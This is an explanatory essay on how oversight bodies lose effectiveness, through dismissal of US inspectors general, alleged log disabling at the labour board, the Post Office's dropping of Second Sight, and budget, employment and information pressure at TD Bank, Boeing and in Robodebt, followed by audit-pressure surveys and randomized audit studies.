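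Chance is a poor explanation for Martin's dismissal the day after his report. Inspectors general issued 1,999 audits, inspections and evaluations in 2025, by Pasternak's count, or about one per office every 13 days. An inspector dismissed on a random date would therefore have roughly an 8% chance of having published something the day before. But very few of those reports criticise the president's most contested project of the month, and Martin had kept his job in the first round of dismissals.

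René Rocque became acting inspector general at the Education Department when Trump dismissed her superior in January. On 23 May 2025 she wrote to House committees that the department had spent six weeks denying or delaying her office's access to documents and staff. Trump replaced her on 4 June. Her office had been examining the effects of the department's job cuts and had not reached a conclusion. Her removal does not fit neatly into "before" or "after", because it followed her complaint of obstruction but preceded any findings about the cuts.

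The Federal Housing Finance Agency supplies a longer sequence. This agency oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and its director, Bill Pulte, had referred several of Trump's opponents to prosecutors for alleged mortgage fraud. Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*, drawing on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the order of events in 2025:

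1. Investigators at Fannie Mae received complaints that senior officials had improperly told staff to open the mortgage records of Letitia James, New York's attorney general.
2. They took the matter to the housing agency's acting inspector general, Joe Allen.
3. Allen sent their report to the prosecutors who were pursuing James, at least partly because it might have helped her defence.
4. The administration asked Allen to step down, and around the same time fired about a dozen people from Fannie Mae's ethics and investigations unit.

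Allen went in early November. Pasternak adds that he had been preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with him.

Around the start of October 2026, Pulte cut the inspector's budget for the coming year by more than 60%. Mother Jones' *Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (2026) quotes the office's acting deputy head, who expected to lose about 40 investigators and with them the ability to investigate mortgage fraud. Pulte justified the cut by saying that the office took a larger share of its agency's spending than comparable offices did. That may well be true, but it is an odd way to judge the office's budget. The office investigates crimes involving Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so its workload depends on the size of those companies and hardly at all on what the agency spends.

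Other removals fit neither pattern. In October 2025 Trump dismissed the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, again without giving proper notice or reasons. No particular report seems to have prompted the dismissal.

Pasternak counts 21 inspectors dismissed between January 2025 and early 2026. Of these, 17 (about 80%) lost their jobs before they could have found anything about the new administration. But a single decision removed all 17. Counting decisions instead of inspectors gives the opposite answer, because removals that followed a report or complaint are then more common.

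In September 2025 the administration also withheld money that Congress had approved for the council that coordinates the inspectors' offices. The council sent 25 employees home, and its website, which carries complaint forms for whistleblowers, went offline for a time. After members of Congress objected, including the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, the administration released some of the money. In March 2026 the Homeland Security inspector, who had stayed in post, told Congress that the department had withdrawn or refused access to at least eight databases.

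Staff numbers across the inspectors' offices fell by about 12% between 2024 and 2026. The rest of the civil service also shrank sharply, so this average doesn't show that anyone singled the inspectors out. The 30% fall at the Treasury's main inspector's office is harder to attribute to the wider decline. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) found that inspectors in cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. Unfilled posts, smaller staffs or greater caution could account for this, and the totals alone can't separate these causes.

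### Earlier presidents, and the same president earlier

Trump had a precedent for dismissing inspectors general en masse, though he was wrong that such dismissals are common. On the day of his inauguration, Reagan told Congress that he had removed the 15 inspectors general that day (*Letter to the Speaker of the House and the President Pro Tempore*, 1981). According to GAO's *Review of Circumstances of the Mass Removal of Statutory Inspectors General* (1981), Congress asked its auditors to find out, among other things, whether anyone had reviewed the inspectors' performance before the removals.

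Reagan then renominated five of the 15. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) quotes the chairman of the relevant House subcommittee as saying that the renominations had eased his worries but the removals had done damage. He thought the worst damage was the impression that inspectors general were ordinary political appointees, who expect to leave when the administration changes. The report's 2023 edition says the controversy died down once Congress had approved Reagan's nominees.

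Reagan dismissed the monitors as early as a president can, yet a third of them came back, so it is hard to see the dismissals as the first step of someone who wanted no monitors. The case is a warning against inferring motive from timing. The Reagan and Trump episodes also differ in important ways. The law in 1981 did not require advance notice of a dismissal, a requirement Congress added in 2008. By January 2026, six of the eight inspectors whom Trump had newly appointed had held political or policy posts in his own administrations, according to a Government Executive count that Pasternak cites.

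Trump's first term is a more telling comparison. He took office in January 2017 and left the inspectors general largely alone for three years, then removed five in 2020. They included the intelligence inspector who had passed on the whistleblower complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the State Department inspector, who was investigating alleged misconduct by the secretary of state. Each time he removed a permanent inspector that year, he notified Congress in advance and said he no longer had confidence in the inspector, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*. Senators of both parties objected that this was not a reason, and Congress tightened the law in 2022.

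So the president waited for findings in his first term but not in his second. This is what the calculation would predict for someone who had learned that late removals look like retaliation and provoke new laws. But there are more ordinary explanations. In 2025 he had more experienced staff, a bolder theory of his constitutional powers and a plan to replace many kinds of officials. In February, for example, he dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. Dellinger's post also had legal protection against dismissal. A judge reinstated him, but an appeals court then let the removal stand while the case continued, as Roll Call's *Appeals court allows Trump removal of Hampton Dellinger* (2025) reports.

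### The labour board's logs

Monitoring software can be attacked without dismissing anyone. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked on computer security at the National Labor Relations Board, sent Congress a sworn disclosure describing such an attack. The board is the federal agency that rules on disputes between employers and unions, and its case files contain confidential testimony and companies' internal information.

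Berulis alleged that staff from DOGE arrived in early March and asked for accounts with the highest level of access, which could read, copy and change almost anything. He said managers told the board's technical staff not to keep records of these accounts and rejected a way of setting them up that would have left a trail. He then noticed that around ten gigabytes of data had left the network, apparently from the case system, that some monitoring tools were off and that logs he expected to find were missing. He also described login attempts from a Russian internet address that used a correct user name and password for one of the new accounts, and said the board's location rules blocked them. When his team prepared to report all this to the federal cyber-security agency, he said, superiors told them to drop it.

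The labour board's spokesman told NPR, the American public radio network, that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the board's systems, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. A White House spokeswoman did not discuss the alleged breach but defended DOGE's work across the executive branch, including at the board.

If Berulis was right, this would be a clear case of disabling the monitor first, because the instruction about logs came before the copying. His account remains an allegation, though, and the denial comes from the organisation whose systems are in question. Logs can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as a short retention period or a setting that someone changed for another purpose. Unusual outbound traffic shows that data moved, but not who moved it. The logs he said were missing would settle the matter, and attacking a log instead of an auditor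 has the practical advantage of removing that evidence.

The disclosure also shows how damage to one monitor affects another. Gerald Connolly, then the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, asked the inspectors general of the labour board and the Labor Department to investigate. The Labor Department's inspector general was one of the 17 dismissed in January, so the request went to a temporary replacement.

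### The Post Office and Second Sight

Most British post offices belong to independent shopkeepers, known as subpostmasters, who had to cover any shortfall in their branch's accounts. From 1999 the Post Office moved those accounts onto Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu's British subsidiary. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office could bring prosecutions itself, and between 1999 and 2015 it used Horizon's figures to prosecute about 700 people.

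For most of that time there was no independent monitor of the software to remove. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior manager in the accounts department, wrote an internal paper defending Horizon. He argued against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and any sign that the organisation doubted its own system could halt its prosecutions. He anticipated the effect of a finding and sought to avoid it by not letting anyone look. Blocking a review in this way happens before there is a monitor to remove, so it would not appear in a list of dismissals.

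In the summer of 2012, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, under pressure from a group of Members of Parliament led by James Arbuthnot. In its interim report, published on 8 July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but it disclosed two faults that had affected 76 branches.

The Post Office emphasised the first half of that sentence in public, but the second half caused alarm internally. A week later Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the Post Office, warned it that the Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for Horizon in court had known of faults and not disclosed them. In August Clarke recorded that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of a new weekly meeting about Horizon's problems.

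Second Sight stayed on for another 20 months, investigating individual complaints for a mediation scheme, but became less and less welcome. In February 2015 Ian Henderson, one of its two lead investigators, told a parliamentary committee that the Post Office was refusing to hand over complete prosecution files. In March the Post Office announced that it would end Second Sight's contract and close the working group that supervised the scheme. It said that it had completed its own investigations and would offer mediation in the remaining cases, except those where a court had already ruled. Second Sight's last general report, in April, was much harsher than its first. It concluded that Horizon could, in some circumstances, be systemically flawed from the user's point of view, and that the Post Office's investigators had often sought repayment or an admission of false accounting without looking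 for the cause of the loss.

Courts later vindicated the subpostmasters. In December 2019, the High Court found in a suit by 555 claimants that the earlier version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. In July 2025, the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report, which deals mainly with the human cost and compensation. Williams reported that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives. He also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the system could produce errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate.

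The Post Office removed the monitor after it had reported a finding, while it was asking for more files and about to report again. The Post Office therefore had a motive to prevent the next report as well as to respond to the last one. The table shows the order of events in each case.

| Monitor | What it had reported | Removal or disabling | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 US inspectors general | Nothing on the new administration | 20 January 1981 | Before |
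| 17 US inspectors general | Nothing on the new administration | 24 January 2025 | Before |
| USAID inspector general | Warning about aid money, 10 February 2025 | 11 February 2025 | 1 day after |
| Labour board's logs (alleged) | Nothing | Early March 2025 | Before |
| Acting Education inspector general | Complaint of obstruction, 23 May 2025 | 4 June 2025 | 12 days after |
| Acting housing finance inspector general | Report passed to prosecutors | Early November 2025 | After |
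| Second Sight | Two faults in Horizon, 8 July 2013 | March 2015 | 20 months after |

The delay in the last row was probably long because MPs had pressed for Second Sight's appointment and were following its work, so the Post Office could not drop it immediately. The USAID inspector had nobody in a comparable position to protect him.

### Courts, media and auditors

Political scientists have studied the same question on a larger scale, asking which institutions an elected government attacks first when it sets out to weaken democracy. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Levitsky and Ziblatt compare such a government to a football team that captures the referees. The referees include courts, prosecutors, tax authorities and regulators. A government that controls them can protect its friends and punish its opponents while seeming to follow the law.

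Studies that compare many countries have found different orders. The V-Dem Institute, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions, described a typical sequence in its democracy report for 2021. Governments first attack the media and civil society, then try to divide the public and discredit opponents, and only later undermine elections. A V-Dem working paper, *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022), instead found that checks within the state, such as courts and legislatures, tend to decline first, and elections last. Neither sequence reveals much about auditors. V-Dem's measure of checks within the state includes a question about whether bodies such as a comptroller or ombudsman would investigate officials, but it combines the answer with ratings of judges and parliament.

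The data also don't show the order of events within a year, and the early moves often come close together. In Hungary, the Fidesz party won a large majority in April 2010. By the end of that year it had put one of its own members of parliament, László Domokos, in charge of the State Audit Office, passed a restrictive media law and taken most budget questions away from the constitutional court. The audit office was among the first targets, and it remained active under its new leadership. In late 2017, a few months before an election, it ruled that the opposition party Jobbik had received illegal support, with penalties of more than 600 million forints.

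In Poland, by contrast, the Law and Justice party moved against the constitutional court and public broadcasting within weeks of taking power in November 2015, but left the head of the Supreme Audit Office, a former politician from the rival Civic Platform, in his post until his term ran out in 2019. It then replaced him with its own finance minister, Marian Banaś. The party had expected to control the office, but it soon fell out with Banaś, and the office became one of its more troublesome critics. In 2021 the office published a damning audit of the government's failed attempt to hold a presidential election by post.

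Two countries are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest why governments target auditors earlier in some cases than in others. A court can quickly strike down a law and a broadcaster can reach voters the same day, whereas an audit office usually reports on last year's spending and cannot order anyone to act on its findings. A government in a hurry therefore has reason to target the court first, unless it expects to need public money that an honest auditor would ask about.

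### The cases nobody hears about

Every example above became public, and removals that follow a finding are more likely to become public because they leave a document, a date and often an angry author. An auditor transferred before looking at anything has little to show a reporter. Suppose that 100 monitors lose their posts, 60 before any finding and 40 after one, and that the press learns of 10% of the early removals and 50% of the late ones. The public then hears of 6 early cases and 20 late ones, so about 77% of the known removals followed a finding, compared with 40% of all removals.

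The events of January 2025 were noticed because 17 people, all public officeholders, were removed at once. The head of compliance at a medium-sized bank who leaves "to pursue other opportunities" does not make the news, and neither does a logging tool that someone forgets to renew. A review that nobody commissioned, like the one Ismay argued against, leaves even less of a record. We can count that case only because the Post Office's paper came out in the inquiry.

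Collections of attacked monitors also have an opposite bias, because they omit people who sought control without attacking a monitor. The claim that those seeking control often target monitors first is about a proportion, so these people must be counted in the denominator. A founder who gains control of a company through special voting shares may never need to interfere with its auditors, and a general who sends tanks to the presidential palace has no reason to start with the audit office. Someone looking for attacks on monitors would not come across either case.

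A fair test would choose a list of systems in advance and follow every one of them. Inspectors general come closest to allowing this, because their posts are public. Since Congress created the posts in 1978, a new president has taken office eight times. On two of those occasions, in 1981 and 2025, the president dismissed inspectors general en masse within days. This record doesn't show which of those presidents, if any, wanted unchecked power, and eight transitions is a small sample. For banks, private companies and AI developers, there is no such public list. A public register of departing audit and compliance chiefs, with the date of each departure and the inquiries then open, would help answer the question more than further scandals would.

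## How does a monitor lose its independence without being dismissed?

A monitor can keep its title and most of its staff but no longer be able to do its job, a change that would not appear in a list of departures. Managers can do this by withholding money, controlling the careers of its staff, or keeping evidence from them. Official inquiries have documented a large case of each, in TD Bank's payment screening, Boeing's safety certification, and Australia's Robodebt debt scheme, respectively.

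### Money: the payments TD Bank did not screen

TD Bank, the American subsidiary of a Toronto group and the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money. In its plea, it accepted as true the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which describes how the bank's screening deteriorated over about a decade. Monitored parties rarely admit so much, so this case is better documented than most.

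The bank's screening software had about 40 rules, but from about 2011 most transactions never reached it. The bank did not screen domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries wages and automatic bill payments), most cheques, or transfers between its own accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion went unscreened, or 92% of all transactions by number and 74% by value.

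Those figures imply that the average unscreened transaction was about $1,250 and the average screened one about $5,000. So the bank did monitor the larger payments, and the Department of Justice accepts that many of the unscreened ones were lower risk. But the bank can't reasonably defend the exclusions as a judgement about risk, because nobody had systematically reviewed them since 2008. In 2012 the bank raised its own risk rating for clearing-house transfers, largely because it was not monitoring them, but it still did not start to monitor them.

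Revenue kept growing, but senior executives expected every department's budget to stay flat from year to year, a policy known inside the group as the "flat cost paradigm". Within that limit, the group's chief anti-money-laundering officer set the compliance budget for both Canada and the United States. The American bank's Bank Secrecy Act officer, who was responsible for day-to-day compliance, needed the chief's approval for the annual budget and for all hiring.

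According to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, the head of the screening technology also reported to the chief officer, with only a secondary line to the Bank Secrecy Act officer. The person responsible for the monitor therefore controlled neither its funding nor its software. TD neither admits nor denies FinCEN's findings, except where they repeat the facts in the plea.

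Both officers listed staying within the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. The earlier model of bribery assumed that a monitor earns a reward for reporting. These officers expected credit for spending less on monitoring, so nobody needed to bribe them.

The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 fiscal year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the chief officer wrote to the executive responsible for the budget about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the budget stayed essentially flat.

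### What the staff warned

Employees noticed the gap early. In 2012, some of them proposed rules for domestic clearing-house transfers, but an executive in the group's compliance function rejected the proposal. Another employee raised the gap in transfers and cheques in 2019 and again in 2020, also without success. These warnings mostly reached middle managers, though some senior leaders also knew of the gap.

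The bank's handling of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a monitor can formally exist but detect nothing. TD offered Zelle from April 2017 but did not screen it until 2020, when it added Zelle payments to two existing rules for wire transfers. Those rules flagged more than $10,000 coming in, or more than $9,000 going out, within five days. Personal customers could send no more than $10,000 by Zelle in thirty days, so their payments could hardly ever trigger the rules. In 2021, compliance executives nevertheless told the bank's regulator that TD was using these rules to monitor Zelle. When staff asked for a rule that suited the product, managers answered, as FinCEN quotes them, that new rules were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

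A fixed budget also gives managers a reason to want fewer alarms, since somebody has to review each one. According to the Department of Justice, the bank added no rules between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. (FinCEN mentions a dozen additions between 2013 and 2015, so the period without additions may have begun slightly later.) When staff proposed changes to the rules on high-risk countries, executives approved only those that would not increase the number of false alarms. According to FinCEN, this meant that staff could take a country off the list but could not add one.

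In 2011 the bank also switched off several rules about large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, but left them off until late 2022. FinCEN calculates that one of these rules would have raised more than 150 alarms about a single group of supposed precious-metals dealers.

TD also stopped checking whether its rules missed suspicious payments. A bank can test a rule by examining payments just below its threshold to see how many were suspicious. In February 2018 another American bank settled with the Department of Justice, partly because it had stopped doing such tests. TD's Bank Secrecy Act officer assured an internal committee that TD tested every rule this way. By then TD had effectively stopped, and over the next five years it tested only one rule.

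By 2018 the programme had a backlog of more than 70,000 unopened alarms, according to FinCEN. In 2019 a senior executive called its resources "really concerning", and the chief officer responded partly by looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous. Branch employees reported customers who repeatedly brought in large amounts of cash. A manager told them to stop reporting the same people for six months because an investigation was already open. Some of the employees concluded that the compliance staff had approved the activity, though the instruction may have been a sensible way to avoid duplicate reports.

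Internal audit, the third line, reported an outdated list of high-risk countries in 2018 and long-overdue reviews of the rules in 2020, and the bank had still not resolved these findings a year after the second report. The Department of Justice says the boards heard about the findings. FinCEN, which is harsher on the auditors, says they tested too little of the screening's coverage, sometimes checked that a safeguard existed but not whether anyone used it, and generally did not highlight money-laundering findings in their reports to the audit committee. Both accounts could be true if the directors received the findings in a form that was easy to overlook.

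Criminals noticed the weakness too, and three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. Da Ying Sze, who led the largest, tried many banks and took most of his business to TD because, he said, its procedures were by far the most permissive. He also gave its employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank's monthly reports in 2020 repeatedly showed companies in his network as extreme outliers. The reports went only to the Bank Secrecy Act officer, who did not read them carefully because she assumed other executives received them too.

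### Did anyone at TD mean to weaken the monitor?

The Department of Justice says the bank's few changes to its rules "almost exclusively—and intentionally" reduced the number of alarms and so the cost of reviewing them. Some people meant the monitor to detect less, but as far as the documents show, their aim was to save money. Neither agency claims that executives wanted launderers as customers or were hiding crimes of their own.

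The official papers use the word "willful" throughout, but in FinCEN's civil cases it requires only reckless disregard or willful blindness, not an improper motive.

Two later episodes look more like concealment. In September 2019 a committee of executives learned that 1.6 million customers had never received a risk score. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. According to FinCEN, the committee recommended against any work on this group and discussed how staff should "align" their messages to regulators. Between August 2023 and February 2024, at least four presentations showed executives how much more a replacement system would cover, but the executives neither told the regulators nor put temporary safeguards in place. The bank estimated that handling the new alarms would take almost three times as many compliance staff, which suggests how much it had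 been saving through the gaps in its monitoring.

### The price, and what followed

TD Bank Group (2024) put the total payment at about $3.09 billion. The Department of Justice imposed $1.8 billion in penalties, FinCEN $1.3 billion, and the OCC, the bank's main regulator, $450 million (OCC, 2024). These add up to more than the total because the penalties overlap. The settlement also barred TD's two American banks from growing beyond $434 billion in assets, which may worry shareholders more than a one-time fine. FinCEN imposed an independent monitor for four years (NYU Compliance & Enforcement) and ordered a review of which employees took part in the failures or did not escalate them.

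Money then became available quickly. The bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, while the investigations were under way. It spent $507 million on repairs in its 2025 fiscal year, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*, and $561 million in 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reports that the bank expects to spend $350 million to $400 million next year and to finish management's part of the work during 2027. Even on that schedule, the repairs will have taken more than two years from the guilty plea.

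Individuals are still facing consequences, mostly at the lower levels. Castanet's *Former TD Bank employee pleads guilty to money laundering facilitation* describes an assistant store manager in New York who took more than $11,000 in gift cards to help launder money. Price's (2026) *TD Bank Must Face Bulk Of Investors' AML Penalties Suit* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge let most of an investors' suit against the bank and some of its executives proceed, because some of the defendants' statements may have played down the problem.

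TD was not the only bank penalized. On 13 October 2026 regulators announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026), a lawyers' summary of the case, says FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. In 2021 the bank had adjusted its rules to produce fewer alarms, with a view to "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of suspicious activity reports. When it finally lowered its alarm thresholds, it expected twice as many investigations and a need for about 750 more staff. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) reports that suspicious activity was still failing to reach the bank's investigators more than a year after an order from its regulator in December 2024.

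### Employment: Boeing's certifiers

The monitors at Boeing had plenty of expertise, but they worked for the company they were checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new type of aircraft meets its safety rules before airlines can fly it. American law allows the FAA to delegate much of this work, and since 2009 it has authorised Boeing to do it through a unit of Boeing's own employees.

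Boeing starts by submitting certification plans that set out how it will show that each part of the design complies. The FAA decides which plans to keep for its own engineers and which to delegate. For the delegated plans, Boeing engineers known as unit members review the tests and calculations and sign statements on the FAA's behalf that the design meets the rules. Under the older form of delegation, the FAA appointed such reviewers individually and dealt with them directly. Under the newer form, Boeing chose and managed them. Boeing also paid them, much as companies pay their external auditors.

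The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing as the project went on. By November 2016 it had handed over 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to a 2021 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that handled delegated work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

There is a good case for this arrangement. The people who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it, and a government salary will not attract many of them. Delegation also saves time, because a designer can ask a certifier down the corridor instead of waiting for an agency. In 2019 Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work in-house. A committee that the transportation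 secretary appointed after the crashes concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle and should continue. These are strong reasons for letting Boeing's engineers check its designs, but much weaker reasons for letting its project managers influence those engineers' pay.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 final report describes several occasions when Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew something important about MCAS and did not pass it on. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed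 describing MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

The same report cites a 2016 survey of these representatives by Boeing itself. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived what the survey called "potential undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures measure perceptions, and some respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary argument about a deadline. But the worry about consequences may matter more for escalation, because a certifier who expects to suffer for reporting pressure has the same incentive to keep quiet whether or not the fear is justified.

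Other inquiries found similar problems. In October 2019, an international group of aviation authorities reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certifiers. In 2021, the FAA's own oversight office interviewed 32 members of the unit, and about a third described obstacles to their independence. The interviews covered a very small share of the unit, but they took place two years after the second crash, when one would expect Boeing's managers to be especially careful not to interfere.

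In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve new unit members on large aircraft and sets penalties for managers who interfere with them. The law also set up a panel of experts, which interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. The panel credited Boeing with reorganising the unit, which reduced the opportunities for interference. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings. It also found that what Boeing's senior managers said about safety didn't match what other employees understood.

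In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX and began issuing them itself. It did the same for the 787 in 2022. Since the end of September 2025, Boeing and the FAA have issued these certificates in alternate weeks, which lets the FAA compare its own findings with Boeing's. The FAA also shortened the term of Boeing's wider authorisation from five years to three in 2022. It renewed the authorisation for another three years in 2025, so Boeing's employees will go on certifying its aircraft until at least 2028 unless the FAA steps in.

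The evidence of intent is mixed, and nobody has shown that Boeing's leaders set out to make the certifiers ineffective. In 2020 the FAA proposed penalties of about $1.25 million, alleging that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had pressured unit members or interfered with their work. In a January 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only one to stand trial. That deception concerned the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, not the company's own certifiers. The inquiries mostly attributed the wider pressure on the unit to schedules, costs and the way Boeing had organised it.

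### Information: Robodebt and the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, lacked a document needed for this investigation. No department set the office's salaries, and nobody cut its budget to stop the investigation.

Robodebt was an automated system for detecting welfare overpayments. It compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in the tax office's records. If a recipient did not explain a difference, the system could spread the annual figure evenly across the year and calculate a debt from the result. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging assigns this person A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, and so produces a debt the person does not owe.

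The law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, went ahead anyway. By early 2017 complaints about false debts had become a national scandal, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation.

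According to the July 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, Social Services then obtained a new internal opinion that accepted averaging as a last resort when no better information was available. It gave the Ombudsman this opinion and withheld the 2014 advice. The new opinion also described the scheme poorly, because the scheme used averaging routinely.

The Ombudsman's office then showed its draft report to the departments. Many monitors do this so that the organisation under review can correct factual mistakes. But an official at Human Services saw it as an opportunity to help write the report, and the Ombudsman adopted some of the department's wording.

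The final report came out in April 2017. It criticised the department's letters, its online system and its treatment of vulnerable people, but did not question whether averaging was lawful. It also called the debts accurate given the information the department had at the time. Ministers and officials later cited the report in the scheme's defence. Averaging continued until November 2019, when the government gave up a test case in the Federal Court. The investigation improved the letters, but it may also have done some harm by making an unlawful scheme look as if an independent office had examined it and found it basically sound.

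This case has the clearest evidence of intent. Holmes concluded that the two departments had acted to mislead and obstruct the Ombudsman. As far as anyone has established, their motive was to avoid a damaging finding against themselves and a scheme that promised large savings. The Post Office had a similar reason to refuse Second Sight complete prosecution files, but Second Sight knew that files were missing and could complain to Parliament. When officials supply one legal opinion and withhold another, the investigator receives what looks like a full answer.

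The consequences have come slowly. The Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. The Public Service Commission found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times between them, but it could not punish those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

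Holmes also recommended a legal duty for heads of departments and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. The government put a bill to Parliament in 2025 that included such a duty. The duty would make incomplete answers riskier for the officials who give them, but investigators would still have to detect those answers.

### How common is pressure on auditors?

Surveys of auditors give a rough idea of how often they face interference. Miller and Rittenberg (2015), in *The Politics of Internal Auditing*, surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America. About 55% said that someone had directed them to omit or modify an important audit finding. Almost half had been told not to audit a high-risk area. Nearly a third had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person. Managers who can use an auditor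 against other people in this way have a reason to keep the auditor.

The 55% includes anyone who had received such an order even once in their career. If the average respondent had spent ten years in the job and each year carried the same independent risk, the figure would imply about an 8% chance per year. Heads of audit who had been pressured may also have been more likely to answer a survey about politics. A manager who asks for a change is sometimes right, because auditors make mistakes. Respondents were asked what they had been told to do, so the figure doesn't show how often findings were changed.

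A larger survey gives a lower figure. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* (2016) drew on the same 2015 survey that asked auditors in 166 countries about the three lines model. Around 23% of audit heads said they had at some point been directed to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding. On the same ten-year assumption, that would mean under 3% a year. The word "valid" probably explains part of the difference, since it excludes honest disputes over whether the auditor was right. The wider range of countries could push the figure either way. Another 11% preferred not to answer, even though the survey was anonymous, which suggests that 23% is, if anything, too low.

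Both surveys are more than ten years old and included only people still in charge of an audit office. An audit head who lost the job after refusing to change a finding would not be in the sample, and neither would one so compliant that nobody ever had to give an order.

### Which step each route disables

The table sets each route against the chain from coverage to correction.

| Route | Step that failed | Was anyone shown to have meant to weaken the monitor? |
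|---|---|---|
| Money (TD Bank) | Coverage, and later review | Yes, to save money; no evidence of a wish to hide crimes |
| Employment (Boeing) | Escalation | The FAA alleged interference by some managers; no evidence of a wider plan |
| Information (Robodebt) | Access to evidence, and so detection | Yes: the Royal Commission found that departments acted to mislead |

The Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme, so in that sense it had full coverage. But investigators who never see the legal advice can examine an unlawful calculation and mistake it for a lawful one. Audit heads ordered to drop a finding lose their ability to escalate, as Boeing's certifiers did, and those whom managers keep away from high-risk areas lose coverage.

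The routes also differ in how easily an outsider could discover them. Anyone with a list of TD's transaction types could have found the gap at any time by comparing the list with the types that reached the software, and the gap became obvious to executives when a new system made almost the same comparison. Pressure on employees leaves fewer traces, though Boeing's own survey detected it about two years before the first crash. Finding the advice that the Ombudsman never saw required a royal commission with the power to compel witnesses.

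## Does monitoring change behaviour, and does it matter who pays the monitor?

Inquiries can establish that TD Bank left most of its payments unscreened, but not how much laundering full screening would have prevented. To measure that, researchers have to assign working monitors to some organisations and not others, preferably at random, and compare how the two groups behave. Economists have done this with village road projects in Indonesia, municipalities in Brazil and factories in India. Monitoring reduced wrongdoing in all three places, though often by less than hoped.

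### Does the prospect of an audit deter theft?

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a road with money from a national development programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's ordinary annual budget. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of these projects. Olken picked some subdistricts at random and, before building began, told their villages that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting. As a result, 283 villages expected an audit and 325 faced the usual 4% chance.

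To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and compared the resulting cost with what the village said it had spent. They also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

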